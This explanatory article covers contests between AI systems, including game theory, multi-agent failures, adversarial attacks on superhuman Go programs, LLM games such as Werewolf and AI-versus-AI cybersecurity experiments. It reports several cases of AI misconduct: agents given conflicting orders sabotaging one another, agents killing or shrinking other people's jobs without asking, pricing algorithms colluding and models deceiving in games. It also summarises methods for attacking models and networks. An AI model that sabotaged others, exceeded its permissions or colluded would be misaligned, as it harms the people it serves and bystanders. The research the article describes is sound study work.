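# AI systems set against one another: contests in security, markets and games, and the safety questions they raise

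## What does it mean to set AI systems against one another?

Computer programs have competed with one another for decades. Chess engines meet in tournaments, trading programs bid against each other on stock exchanges, and spam filters try to block each new kind of spam. The newer competitors are AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps by choosing and taking actions. The person or organisation an agent acts for is its principal. The line between an agent and an ordinary program is blurry, as Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a survey for the Cooperative AI Foundation, a non-profit that supports research on cooperation among AI systems.

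AI systems are set against one another when they act for opposing sides, so that one side's gain is at least partly the other's loss. They don't have to communicate. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, 2025) counts agents as interacting even if they only change an environment they share, and many contests happen entirely this way, for example when one system moves a price or deletes a file.

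### Two contests on paper

Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, classifies contests by how far the sides' interests conflict. In a zero-sum contest, one side gains exactly what the other loses. In a mixed-motive contest, the sides' interests partly overlap and partly conflict.

In a zero-sum contest, for example, an attacker might choose one of two servers to attack each night, while a defender can guard only one. The payroll server is worth 3 to the attacker and the mail server 1, but attacking a guarded server gains nothing. Each cell below gives the attacker's payoff, then the defender's.

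| | Defender guards payroll | Defender guards mail |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker tries payroll** | 0, 0 | 3, −3 |
| **Attacker tries mail** | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |

A best response is the strategy that does best against a given strategy of the opponent. If the defender guards payroll, the attacker's best response is to try mail. The defender's best response is then to guard mail, the attacker's is to switch back to payroll, and the cycle repeats without end. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no side can gain by changing only its own strategy, and no single cell of this table is an equilibrium.

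Both sides have to randomise to reach an equilibrium. If the defender guards payroll with probability *p*, an attack on payroll gains 3(1 − *p*) on average and an attack on mail gains *p*. These are equal at *p* = 3/4, where the attacker gains nothing by favouring either server. Likewise, if the attacker tries payroll with probability *q*, the defender loses 1 − *q* on average by guarding payroll and 3*q* by guarding mail, which are equal at *q* = 1/4. The attacker therefore tries payroll, the more valuable server, only one night in four, because the defender usually guards it, and gains 3/4 a night on average.

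The defender's mix holds the average loss to 3/4 whatever the attacker does. Hammond and colleagues point out that this is why designers can build very strong players of two-sided zero-sum games without knowing who the opponent will be. As a practical example, Schroeder de Witt cites ARMOR, a system at Los Angeles International Airport built on a model in which the defender commits to a randomised strategy and the attacker then plays a best response to it.

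That reassurance doesn't extend to mixed-motive contests. For example, two agents working for different principals might submit jobs to the same computer. Each can limit its requests, or flood the queue with repeated ones to get its own jobs in first.

| | Agent B holds back | Agent B floods |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent A floods** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 5 by flooding and 3 by holding back. If B floods, A gets 1 by flooding and 0 by holding back. Flooding is A's best response either way, and B faces the same choice, so the only equilibrium is for both to flood. They end with 1 each when 3 each was available. This is the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two suspects who each do better by betraying the other. Holding back is called "cooperating" and flooding is called "defecting". If the same agents meet repeatedly, the threat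 of retaliation can make cooperation worthwhile, but it does not guarantee it.

The example is realistic. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments in which agents managed job queues on a system with limited bandwidth. With no other way to coordinate, they set up programs that polled the system 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million job requests, of which the system accepted 117.

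Both agents in the table are working properly, and each does what its principal would want, given what the other is doing. Hammond and colleagues therefore argue that alignment, in the narrow sense of making a system act on its principal's values and preferences, is not enough to make groups of agents safe.

### How such contests come about

Some contests are arranged deliberately, as in tournaments and, more importantly, in training. In self-play, developers train a system by having it play against copies or earlier versions of itself, a method that was critical to the success of the Go program AlphaGo. In arranged contests, one party sets the rules and payoffs and can stop the game.

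Other contests arise when people deploy agents to do work such as defending a network or trading shares, because the agents then compete with whatever the other side is running. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, lists several such contests that are already routine. Retailers' pricing systems react to competitors' live prices many times a day, advertisers' bidding systems meet in auctions that clear within milliseconds, and automated bidders sell power from a large battery in South Australia. The people and organizations that deploy these systems know they have rivals, but usually none of them designed the contest as a whole.

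AI systems can also come into conflict without anyone intending it. Anthropic gave three agents incompatible orders for the same server, without telling any of them about the others, and they began to sabotage one another. A more mundane kind of unintended conflict is probably more common. Reid and colleagues warn that a company may build a service agent for human customers and then find it dealing with a customer's agent, which the company does not control.

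A contest's origin only partly predicts its payoffs. Games arranged for training are often strictly zero-sum. Hammond and colleagues think true zero-sum settings are fairly rare outside the laboratory, and in most contests that arise from deployment or by accident, both sides can end up worse off.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues classify failures in groups of agents by the agents' goals and by whether people want the agents to cooperate.

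Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate despite having the same goal. In one example, a driving model trained on American conventions pulled right for emergency vehicles while another trained on Indian conventions pulled left, and the two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations.

Conflict is a failure to cooperate when goals differ. This broad definition covers any mixed-motive outcome that could have been better for one agent without being worse for another, from wars to the flooded queue above. When Piatti and colleagues had language models share simulated resources such as a fishing lake, even the best models prevented collapse in only 54% of runs.

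Collusion is cooperation that nobody outside the group wants. After German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms, margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors.

These examples are not equally strong evidence. The driving experiment created the clash by training the models on opposite rules, so it illustrates the failure but provides little evidence of how often to expect it. The unspecialised models failed in 2 of 40 simulations. The fishing results come from 2024 models. The petrol figures describe a real market, but inferring collusion from margins requires further argument.

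The distinction also matters for forecasting. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to shrink as agents get better at communicating and reasoning about others. They do not expect the same of conflict and collusion, which stem from the agents' incentives and may get worse as agents become more skilled. None of the three can arise in a strictly zero-sum contest between two sides, because neither side can gain by cooperating, but the contest can still harm bystanders.

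The survey adds seven conditions that make failure more likely: private information, network effects, selection pressures, unstable feedback between adapting agents, difficulty making credible commitments, goals or abilities that only the group has, and security weaknesses specific to groups. Most of this was still a forecast when the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report* summarised it in February 2025. By August 2026, the foundation's research strategist, Anderson, described three prominent incidents in which groups of agents played an important part, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*.

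Anderson also points out that a developer who tries hard to prevent one of the three failures can make another worse. Training agents to work smoothly together may make them more likely to collude, while training them to resist exploitation may make them more combative and harder to correct.

### Why testing each system alone is not enough

Developers mostly test AI systems one at a time, but systems that pass individually are not guaranteed to be safe together. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves this with a deliberately minimal counterexample, in which a forbidden capability requires two others at once. If one agent has the first and another has the second, each passes because it cannot reach the forbidden capability alone, but together they can. The proof does not show how often real systems fail this way. Finding that out requires studying how agents interact, and contests add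 difficulties of their own.

One is that opponents adapt. In the two-server example, suppose a developer tests a defending agent only against attackers who try payroll. An agent that always guards payroll gets a perfect score, but that score holds only while attackers keep trying payroll. Once the agent is deployed and attackers notice the mail server, it loses 1 every night, when randomising would have limited its average loss to 3/4. Learning systems make this problem harder. Hammond and colleagues note that Q-learning, a standard method of learning from rewards, converges on the best policy under modest conditions when one agent learns alone, but can cycle without settling when several learn at once.

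Speed also makes these systems harder to supervise. A person who supervises one agent can often step in before a mistake spreads. Reid and colleagues observe that when agents react to each other, a failure can run through the whole system before anyone intervenes, and review procedures designed for human-paced work receive more cases than they can handle. The standard example is the flash crash of 2010, when US shares lost roughly $1 trillion in value in 15 minutes. Slowing down one's own agent is a poor remedy if the rival's agent stays fast.

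Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes at the same time. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, gave 16 identical agents one job each and a choice of two servers. The larger server could process six jobs a round, and the smaller could process two. When the agents could see the previous round's traffic, all 16 went to the larger server. The ten whose jobs weren't processed then all moved to the smaller one, and the eight still waiting after that all moved back. This happened in all 12 groups. Each group took four rounds to finish the jobs, which a sensible split would have finished in two.

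In a later test with a different model, nine agents remained and all nine chose the larger server, leaving the other idle. This was not even an equilibrium, because each agent had a two-in-three chance of success on the larger server and would have been certain to succeed if it alone had switched. If only one agent had been tested, its choice of the larger server would have looked reasonable.

Similar agents are likely to make the same choice in a prisoner's dilemma, but they can just as well both defect as both cooperate. Some decision theorists argue that an agent facing a near-copy of itself should cooperate, since the copy will probably make the same choice. In Anthropic's repeated version of the game, however, agents that could talk to each other settled on the same strategy and then all defected at once. Anthropic expects more variety outside the laboratory, where agents have different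 histories and come from different developers. Even small differences can lead agents to act differently. When Ezaki and colleagues gave each agent a distinct number, with no instruction about how to use it, agents built on two of the models spread themselves across the servers and completed more jobs.

The last difficulty is who has authority over the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems in which one organisation governs every agent, systems in which several organisations accept common rules (such as a marketplace), and open environments with no central authority. The further a deployment is from the first arrangement, the fewer of the remedies any one organisation can apply by itself.

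*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) measured how much worse groups do when each person has a separate AI agent instead of sharing one, even when the people are not enemies. In one of its four environments, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for everyone's jobs. A single Claude Opus 5 agent serving all of them achieved 64% of the best possible result. Separate Opus 5 agents, one for each researcher, achieved 30%, even though they could message one another. Agents built on some other models repeatedly killed or shrank other people's jobs without asking, though Opus 5 agents never did.

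Paliskara and colleagues also found ways to fix these failures. Groups of four and eight agents outperformed the single shared agent when a lead agent was added and told to rank jobs by value. In another environment, where agents competed to get software changes merged before a deadline, Opus 5 agents needed only a common order of priority, not a leader. But every fix depended on someone who could instruct all the agents, and no one has that authority over both a company and the criminals attacking its network.

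The obvious response is to test agents together. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* advises deployers, the organisations that put AI systems to use, to look for behaviour that emerges when agents interact, even if each agent has already been judged safe. Reid and colleagues agree, but warn that the number of possible situations multiplies with every agent added, and that the same starting point can lead to different outcomes on different runs. According to Anderson, the safety documents that developers publish with new models contain almost no tests of this kind, apart from some basic ones for Claude Opus 5 and a simulated business competition called Vending Bench Arena. Rival developers would have to cooperate to test their agents against each other, and Hammond and colleagues expect commercial secrecy to hinder this. Attackers will not supply their agents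 at all, so defenders have to guess what those agents will be like and test against that.

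## What have games shown about AI systems that play to win?

In a game, researchers can supply both sides, whereas real attackers won't share their agents for testing. Researchers can also play as many matches as their budget allows and know exactly who won. For decades they used games to find out whether programs could beat the best humans, as Deep Blue did at chess, AlphaGo at Go and Libratus at poker. More recently, they have studied how such strong programs can still lose, which matters more once real opponents are looking for weaknesses.

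### Learning by self-play

Many of the strongest game programs learned by self-play. One is KataGo, an open-source Go program that plays far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes how it learns. Its neural network mainly outputs a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning from the current position. Training repeats three steps.

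1. The program plays a game against itself. Before each move it searches ahead, using the move probabilities to choose which continuations to explore and the win estimates to judge where they lead.
2. The training procedure adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the search's choices, and its win estimates come closer to the actual result.
3. The adjusted network plays the next batch of games.

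Searching ahead usually finds better moves than the network's first guess, so the network keeps getting something better to imitate. Its opponent improves at the same pace, so the games never become too easy.

Learning to beat the latest opponent is not always progress. Suppose a program learning rock-paper-scissors plays mostly rock. The next version learns to beat it with paper, the one after that switches to scissors, and the one after that goes back to rock. Every version beats its predecessor, yet after three rounds the program is back where it started. Games like this, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, are called non-transitive.

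In theory, a player can fix this by responding to the average of everything the opponent has played so far, not just to its latest version. Each new switch then shifts the average a little less, and the mix settles towards one-third each. Wang and colleagues note that idealised versions of self-play provably reach an equilibrium. Real training only approximates these versions. Some researchers had hoped this would matter less among the strongest players, because real games seem to become more transitive as players improve.

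Another approach is to train against a varied population of opponents. The classic case is AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 program for the strategy game StarCraft II. As Zong, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems*, its main agents trained in a "league" alongside exploiters, which looked for the main agents' weaknesses, and past versions of agents, which kept the main agents from forgetting how to beat earlier strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, a main agent that drifted towards rock would soon meet an exploiter playing paper. If it then switched entirely to scissors, an old rock-playing version would still be in the league to beat it. AlphaStar rivalled top professionals, but those results don't show how it would do against an opponent built specifically to beat it.

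A bigger pool of opponents is not always better. In *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control*, Quick, Nilsen and colleagues (2026) trained controllers for a simulated wind farm against an adversary that falsified their sensor readings. Some controllers faced only the latest adversary, some faced a pool of all earlier ones, and some learned at the same time as their adversary. The best controller had faced only the latest adversary. In its worst case, it produced about 8% more power than ordinary operation, while another controller lost 39%. However, some controllers trained the same way lost the ability to run the farm when the sensors were accurate, and Quick and colleagues think it likely that none of the three methods would ever stabilize. The study is weak evidence against using pools of opponents in general, because the farm had only two turbines and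 the researchers picked each method's best controller after seeing the scores.

### Exploitability

A strategy's exploitability is how much a perfectly adapted opponent could win against it, beyond what the opponent would get if both sides played perfectly. Take a player who chooses rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss. An opponent who always plays paper beats the rocks, ties with the papers and loses to the scissors:

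0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.1 points a game.

Always playing rock would average 0, and always playing scissors would lose 0.1 on average, so paper is the best response. If both sides play perfectly, each averages 0, so this player's exploitability is 0.1. A player who chooses each option one-third of the time has an exploitability of 0.

The weakness might never show in the player's record. The player breaks even against opponents who choose evenly or always play rock, and loses overall only to somebody who plays a lot of paper. The person playing paper isn't a strong player in general. Always playing paper has an exploitability of 1, the worst possible, because it loses every game to an opponent who always plays scissors.

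Go has roughly 10^172 possible positions, too many for anyone to calculate a program's exploitability exactly, so researchers train an attacker against the program and measure how much the attacker wins. This gives a lower bound on exploitability, because a better attacker might succeed even if this one fails.

### Beating superhuman Go programs

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained attackers to beat simulated humanoid robots at tasks such as penalty shootouts. The attackers won, even though the robots had trained by self-play against random old versions of their opponents. But the robots were worse than humans at these tasks, so perhaps they lost just because they were weak players.

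Wang and colleagues tested that explanation on KataGo. They trained an attacker only against frozen copies of the program, starting with early, weak versions and moving on to stronger ones as the attacker began to win. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position to predict its replies, but had no access to the network's weights.

Wang and colleagues' first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and training it took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. When the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

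The researchers then trained another attacker against the patched version of KataGo. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. KataGo is much stronger than the best humans when it searches 4,096 steps per move, but at that setting the attacker won 97.3% of games against the original version and 95.7% against the patched one. Even with 10 million steps, which can take more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer, KataGo lost 72% of 50 games. Training this attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

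The attacker was bad at Go, and human amateurs beat it. Non-transitivity, where A beats B and B beats C but C beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors, persisted here at high skill, contrary to the hope that it would fade.

People could also copy the method. A Go expert on the team studied the attacker's games and then, without computer help, beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time on a public server. The expert even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. Other players used the trick against several other top programs. The attacking program itself did much worse against other programs, winning only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo.

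KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with these rings. The old attacker soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of 400 games against an updated KataGo.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was the approach KataGo's developers had introduced at least a year earlier. The second was nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns improving. For the third, they replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, in case the old design made it misjudge large rings. They trained new attackers against each defended program.

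| Defended program | Attack | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Two-stone "gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, new attacker | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, new attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
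| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

All three defences failed, mostly to variations on the same trick. People find the new rings no harder to handle than the old ones. Changing the network didn't help, so Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never learn what they all overlook. They didn't train a Go program in a league to test this.

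The defences did make attacks harder. The new attacker in the table needed less than 5% of the defender's computing power to win when the defender searched little, but it almost always lost when the defender searched more. In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues think the results favour attackers overall. They also suggest that a defender trained on enough different attacks might become fully robust, but this would require ways to find attacks with less computing power. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one candidate, MADRID, which searches for game situations that expose a program's weaknesses without training an attacker.

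### Contests between language models

Language models can now play many games without special training. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports a large set of contests on a platform run by Kaggle, Google's data-science competition site. The models were among the best available in February 2026. Newer ones have since overtaken them, but the pattern of results is still interesting.

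Each pair of models played 40 games of chess and 20,000 hands of two-player poker. They played every poker deal twice, swapping cards the second time, to reduce the effect of luck. The third game was Werewolf, in which two of eight players are secretly werewolves. Each night the werewolves eliminate someone, and each day all the players discuss who the werewolves might be and vote on whom to expel.

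Google's Gemini 3 Pro came first in chess and Werewolf but eighth of ten in poker, where it lost money. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 won at poker and was the only model that had an advantage over every opponent. GPT-5 mini finished last by a wide margin, yet it won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro. Grok 4 had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents, but it came third on winnings because it took so much from weak ones.

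Rankings like these depend on who enters. If one player always plays rock, one always plays paper and one always plays scissors, all three tie. If two more rock players join, paper comes out on top, although nobody has become better. *Re-Evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) shows that Elo ratings, the standard way to rank chess players, are sensitive to this kind of duplication, and proposes a rating method that is not. Game Arena uses that method for Werewolf. Even a perfect ranking of the entrants would not measure how exploitable they are, because none of them trained to beat a particular rival.

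In *WOLF*, Agarwal, Rana and colleagues (2025) also had language models play Werewolf to study lying and lie detection. The werewolves won 70 of 100 games, the villagers won 10, and 20 ended without a winner. These results seem to show that models are much better at deceiving than at catching deceivers, which is how Agarwal and colleagues interpret them.

But the rules already favour the werewolves. Suppose the players expel someone at random every day and nobody prevents a night-time elimination. After the first night, five villagers and two werewolves remain. Working through every possible sequence of expulsions from there gives the villagers an 8 in 35 chance of winning, or about 23%, and the werewolves 77%. The werewolves' 70% therefore doesn't show that they lied skilfully. The villagers' 10% is more informative, because they would probably have won more often by voting at random, though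 the unfinished games make the comparison rough.

The lie-detection results are harder to use. After each statement, the speaker privately recorded whether it was deceptive, and the other players guessed. They were right 52% of the time. Speakers labelled 69% of statements deceptive, so guessing "deceptive" every time would have been more accurate. Villagers labelled their own statements deceptive almost as often as werewolves did, which suggests that players applied the label to ordinary caution as well as lying. Agarwal and colleagues also report that werewolves deceived 31% of the time, which doesn't match the counts in their own results.

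In a different kind of contest, AI models write the programs that play the games. *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces AAArena, built from 12 games used in a programming competition at Tsinghua University and 1,920 archived programs by human contestants. An AI agent reads the rules, writes a program, watches replays and revises its code. It gets 128 test matches against opponents of its choice and 16 evaluations against all the human-written programs for that game.

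Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reached first place in six of twelve games. No model came first in the other six, where the best placings ranged from second to fifteenth. Complicated rules seem to be part of the reason. Models came first in five of the six games with the shortest rule descriptions but only one of the six with the longest. Yang and colleagues also gave another model, GLM-5.3, three times the practice budget on four games. It improved in two and came first in none.

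The choice of practice opponents mattered, as it did in AlphaStar's league. In all three games where Yang and colleagues tested this, GLM-5.3 did worst when it practised only against the top four human-written programs. It did better when it chose its own opponents or worked its way up the rankings, perhaps because it learned little from losing badly.

First place in AAArena is still a limited result, because each run keeps its best score from repeated evaluations against the same unchanging human programs. A human contestant who could study the winning program might find a weakness in it, as the Go expert did with KataGo.

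### What carries over outside games

The best-supported lesson is that strong average performance doesn't guarantee safety against an opponent looking for weaknesses, and fixing one weakness may only lead the opponent to another. This has happened outside games too. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an attack on a neural network that corrects errors in quantum computers. Retraining the network cut successful attacks at its main weak point by 96%, from 36,610 to 1,339, but a newly trained attacker then found a different weak point.

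Training against an attacker can still help a lot. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), an attacking language model and a defending one trained against each other. One established method of tricking models into harmful answers worked 45% of the time on the original Qwen model but only 7% of the time on the trained defender. The rate fell less, from 62% to 25%, for a method that doesn't produce readable text and wasn't the main target of the training. As in Go, the defence was strongest against the kind of attack it had trained for.

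Tseng and colleagues argue that robustness should be even harder to achieve in the real world. A Go attacker can only place a stone or pass, while real-world attackers have far more options. Defending a Go program also doesn't have to make it play worse, whereas the error-correcting network's accuracy on ordinary data fell from about 96% to 94.5% after retraining.

The Go attackers, however, had advantages that real-world attackers may lack. They could practise as much as they liked against a copy that never changed. A company can limit access to its system, watch for repeated probing and update its defences during an attack. These measures help less if the system is open-source, or resembles one that is, because attackers can then practise in private.

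Other results depend on games having fixed rules and known payoffs. Self-play works because the program can play millions of games and always find out who won. A company negotiating a contract gets few attempts and may never learn whether it could have done better. In mixed-motive contests, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees a good result against every opponent. Researchers have simulated business contests and nuclear crises to get closer to such situations, but someone still has to decide what counts as winning.

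Skill at one game is also a poor guide to skill elsewhere. Kelly (2026) writes in Google DeepMind's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* that Werewolf tests the abilities agents need to work with people and other agents in business. That may be partly true, but Gemini 3 Pro's skill at Werewolf didn't carry over even to another game, poker.

Kelly also presents Werewolf as a safe place to study manipulation. The game is useful for measuring how well models deceive and spot deception, but not how inclined they are to deceive, because the rules assign some players to lie.

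## When AI attacks and AI defends a computer network, which side has the advantage?

The Go attacker needed only one weakness in KataGo, while KataGo had to play soundly everywhere. Many security researchers think network defenders face the same problem. They discuss it in terms of the offence-defence balance, which is how hard it is to attack successfully compared with defending successfully, for a given level of resources on each side. Resources are part of the definition because they affect who wins. If a criminal group spends ten times as much on breaking into a clinic as the clinic spends on security, its success is weak evidence that attacking is easier. AI makes both attack and defence easier, so it shifts the balance only if it helps one side more.

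Experiments that set AI attackers against AI defenders have not found that either has a general advantage. The results depend mostly on how much of the network the defender controls and what the researchers count as a successful defence.

### The case for each side

An attacker needs only one way into a network, while a defender has to close all of them. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of security for AI agents, treats this as the central difficulty of defence. Anthropic made the same point after entering its Claude models in seven security competitions in 2025, and expected AI to make defence harder, at least in the near term. Attackers can also try again when they fail. Defenders have to be more careful, because a faulty repair can take down a hospital's records system just as an attack can. This is one reason repairs are slow to reach real networks.

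The defender knows the network and can change it before the attack begins, while an attacker has to discover the layout, software and passwords from outside. After getting through one gap, the attacker usually has to take several more steps, and the defender may need to catch only one of them to stop the attack.

A hypothetical example shows how these arguments fit together. Suppose a company has 50 servers that face the internet, and each has a 98% chance of being secure. The chance that all 50 are secure is 0.98^50, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one gap is about 64%. Suppose also that an attacker who finds a gap needs five more steps to reach anything valuable, and that the defenders have a 30% chance of catching and expelling the attacker at each step. One attempt then succeeds with probability 0.7^5, or about 17%. If nothing changes between attempts, an attacker who tries ten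 times succeeds at least once about 84% of the time. If the defenders close the gap as soon as they catch the first attempt, the attacker's chance stays at 17%.

The case for each side having the advantage has some merit. Much depends on how easily attackers can retry and how fast defenders can respond, and AI could change both.

### The first all-machine tournament

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, held the Cyber Grand Challenge in Las Vegas in August 2016. More than 100 teams registered, and seven reached the final, which ran for eleven hours without human intervention. Each team's system received compiled programs it had never seen, without the source code. It had to find flaws in them, patch its own copies and write attacks that worked on its rivals'. A referee system ran all the attacks and patches.

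These systems predated modern language models. The one with the highest attack score combined two older methods of finding flaws, fuzzing and symbolic execution. Fuzzing runs a program on huge numbers of semi-random inputs to see whether any crash it. It is fast, but it gets stuck when the program requires a specific input, such as a particular eight-digit number. Symbolic execution treats the input as an unknown and works out a value that would pass the check, so fuzzing can continue from there.

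The scoring made patching a gamble. In each round, a team's score for a program was 100 multiplied by three factors:

- availability, from 0 to 1, depending on whether the program still worked properly and at full speed
- security, which was 2 if no rival broke in and 1 if any did
- attack, which rose from 1 to 2 with the share of rivals the team broke into

Installing a patch took the program offline for a round, which reduced that round's score to zero. A team that attacks nobody earns 100 points a round while a rival is breaking into its program. If it patches, it earns 0 in the first round and 200 in each later one, so it catches up after two rounds and is ahead from the third. If nobody is breaking in, the team already earns 200 a round, and it loses 200 points by patching for protection it may never need. Rivals could also study a patch to find the flaw it fixed. A team that patched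 everything at once could therefore do worse than one that waited.

The security start-up ForAllSecure won the $2 million first prize with its system, Mayhem. Partway through the final, Mayhem developed a fault and stopped submitting its work reliably, but its lead was large enough to win anyway. It then competed against 14 human teams at the DEF CON hacker convention and finished last.

### Repair without an opponent

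DARPA's next contest of this kind, the AI Cyber Challenge, no longer included attacks. Seven teams built systems that used language models to search 54 million lines of code based on real open-source software. The organisers had planted 63 flaws in the code, and teams scored points for finding flaws, proving they were real and patching them quickly.

According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems in the final found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). DARPA describes the 68% as a share of the flaws found, but it is a share of all 63. The systems patched 80% of the flaws they found. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. They took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch, and each task cost about $152. In the semifinal a year earlier, the systems had found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%.

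These totals combine the results of seven systems, so an organisation that runs only one should expect to find fewer flaws. Even together, the seven left 20 planted flaws unpatched. The contest showed that AI can repair software quickly and cheaply. We can't tell from it which side gains more, because attackers can use the same flaw-finding software, and DARPA is releasing all seven systems to the public. The side that searches a piece of code first benefits, though a defender still has to install the patch.

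The survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* notes that an automatic patch can also introduce a new flaw or break older parts of a program. It argues that defenders will gain a dependable advantage only when they can prove automatically that a patch does neither.

### How the definition of success decides the answer

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, tested attack and defence together in 23 matches on Hack The Box, a platform where people practise hacking. In each 15-minute match, two teams received identical Linux machines with security flaws. Each team had one agent to defend its own machine and another to attack its rival's, and all the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025. A team could earn up to 300 points for capturing hidden files on the rival's machine and up to 200 for keeping its own services running.

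Each match had two teams, making 46 team deployments. The first four rows below use Balassone and colleagues' own measures. The last two come from counting their match-by-match results differently.

| What counts as success | Deployments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker gets into the rival's machine | 13 of 46 | 28.3% |
| Defender patches at least one flaw | 25 of 46 | 54.3% |
| Defender patches a flaw and services stay fully up | 11 of 46 | 23.9% |
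| Defender patches a flaw, services stay fully up and nobody gets in | 7 of 46 | 15.2% |
| Nobody gets in, with or without a patch | 33 of 46 | 71.7% |
| Nobody gets in and services stay fully up, with or without a patch | 18 of 46 | 39.1% |

Which side has the advantage depends on what counts as a successful defence. If patching one flaw is enough, defence leads by 25 successes to 13. A gap at least that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time if the two success rates were equal. But a machine can have several flaws, and a patch that shuts down the service is of little use to its owner. When services must also stay up, defence falls to 11 successes, slightly behind the attackers' 13. When defenders must also keep every attacker out, it falls to 7.

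Balassone and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between attack and either of the stricter kinds of defence. They call this near-parity, but their sample is too small to show that. Under the strictest definition of defence, the 95% confidence interval runs from a lead of about 4 percentage points for defence to a lead of about 30 for attack, so attackers could still have a large advantage.

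The strictest definition also counts some good outcomes as failures. Besides the 13 intrusions and the 7 complete defences, there were 26 deployments in which nobody got in, but the defender patched nothing or lost some uptime. In 11 of these, the services stayed fully up, so the machine's owner would have seen no harm that day. But those defenders hadn't fixed anything, so the attackers probably just lacked the time or skill, and a better attacker might have got in. Counting all 33 deployments without an intrusion as successful defences would therefore overstate how strong the defenders were.

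Downtime mattered as much as it had in 2016. Twelve matches were draws, and only 3 of the 11 wins came from capturing files. The other 8 were decided by which team kept its services running better. Defending agents often broke something by changing settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote login.

Several features of the experiment favoured defence. The defending agents could log in to their machines with full administrative rights, while the attacking agents started with only a network address. Fifteen minutes is also a short time for an attack with several stages, and only one team gained full control of its rival's machine. Both sides needed human help at times, and the performance of a 2025 model is a poor guide to what AI attackers and defenders can do now.

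The researchers also had a commercial interest. Several of them work for Alias Robotics, which develops the agent software in the study, and the paper ends by recommending that software to defenders. They published the result of every match, so the counts are easy to check, but their claim that nobody has substantiated an attacker advantage deserves more caution.

### Guarding one machine or all of them

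Some of the same researchers then moved to larger networks and longer attacks. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an attacking agent achieved in simulated networks with and without an AI defender. The attacker ran on Claude Opus 4.6, then one of the strongest models. The defender ran on either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a smaller model from Alias Robotics that an organisation can run on its own computers.

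In one set of tests, the attacker had an hour to capture files from a network of 6 or 30 machines. The researchers placed the defender on a single machine that seemed to control an important route, on every machine separately, or in a central position with access to all of them.

| Network | No defender | One machine guarded | An agent on every machine | One central agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | 6 of 6 files | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
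| 30 machines | 20 of 30 files | 18 to 21 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

Guarding one machine achieved little because, as with the payroll and mail servers, the attacker went to another machine with the same flaw. For the larger network, the researchers tried guarding three different machines, and in one run the attacker captured one more file than it had with no defender.

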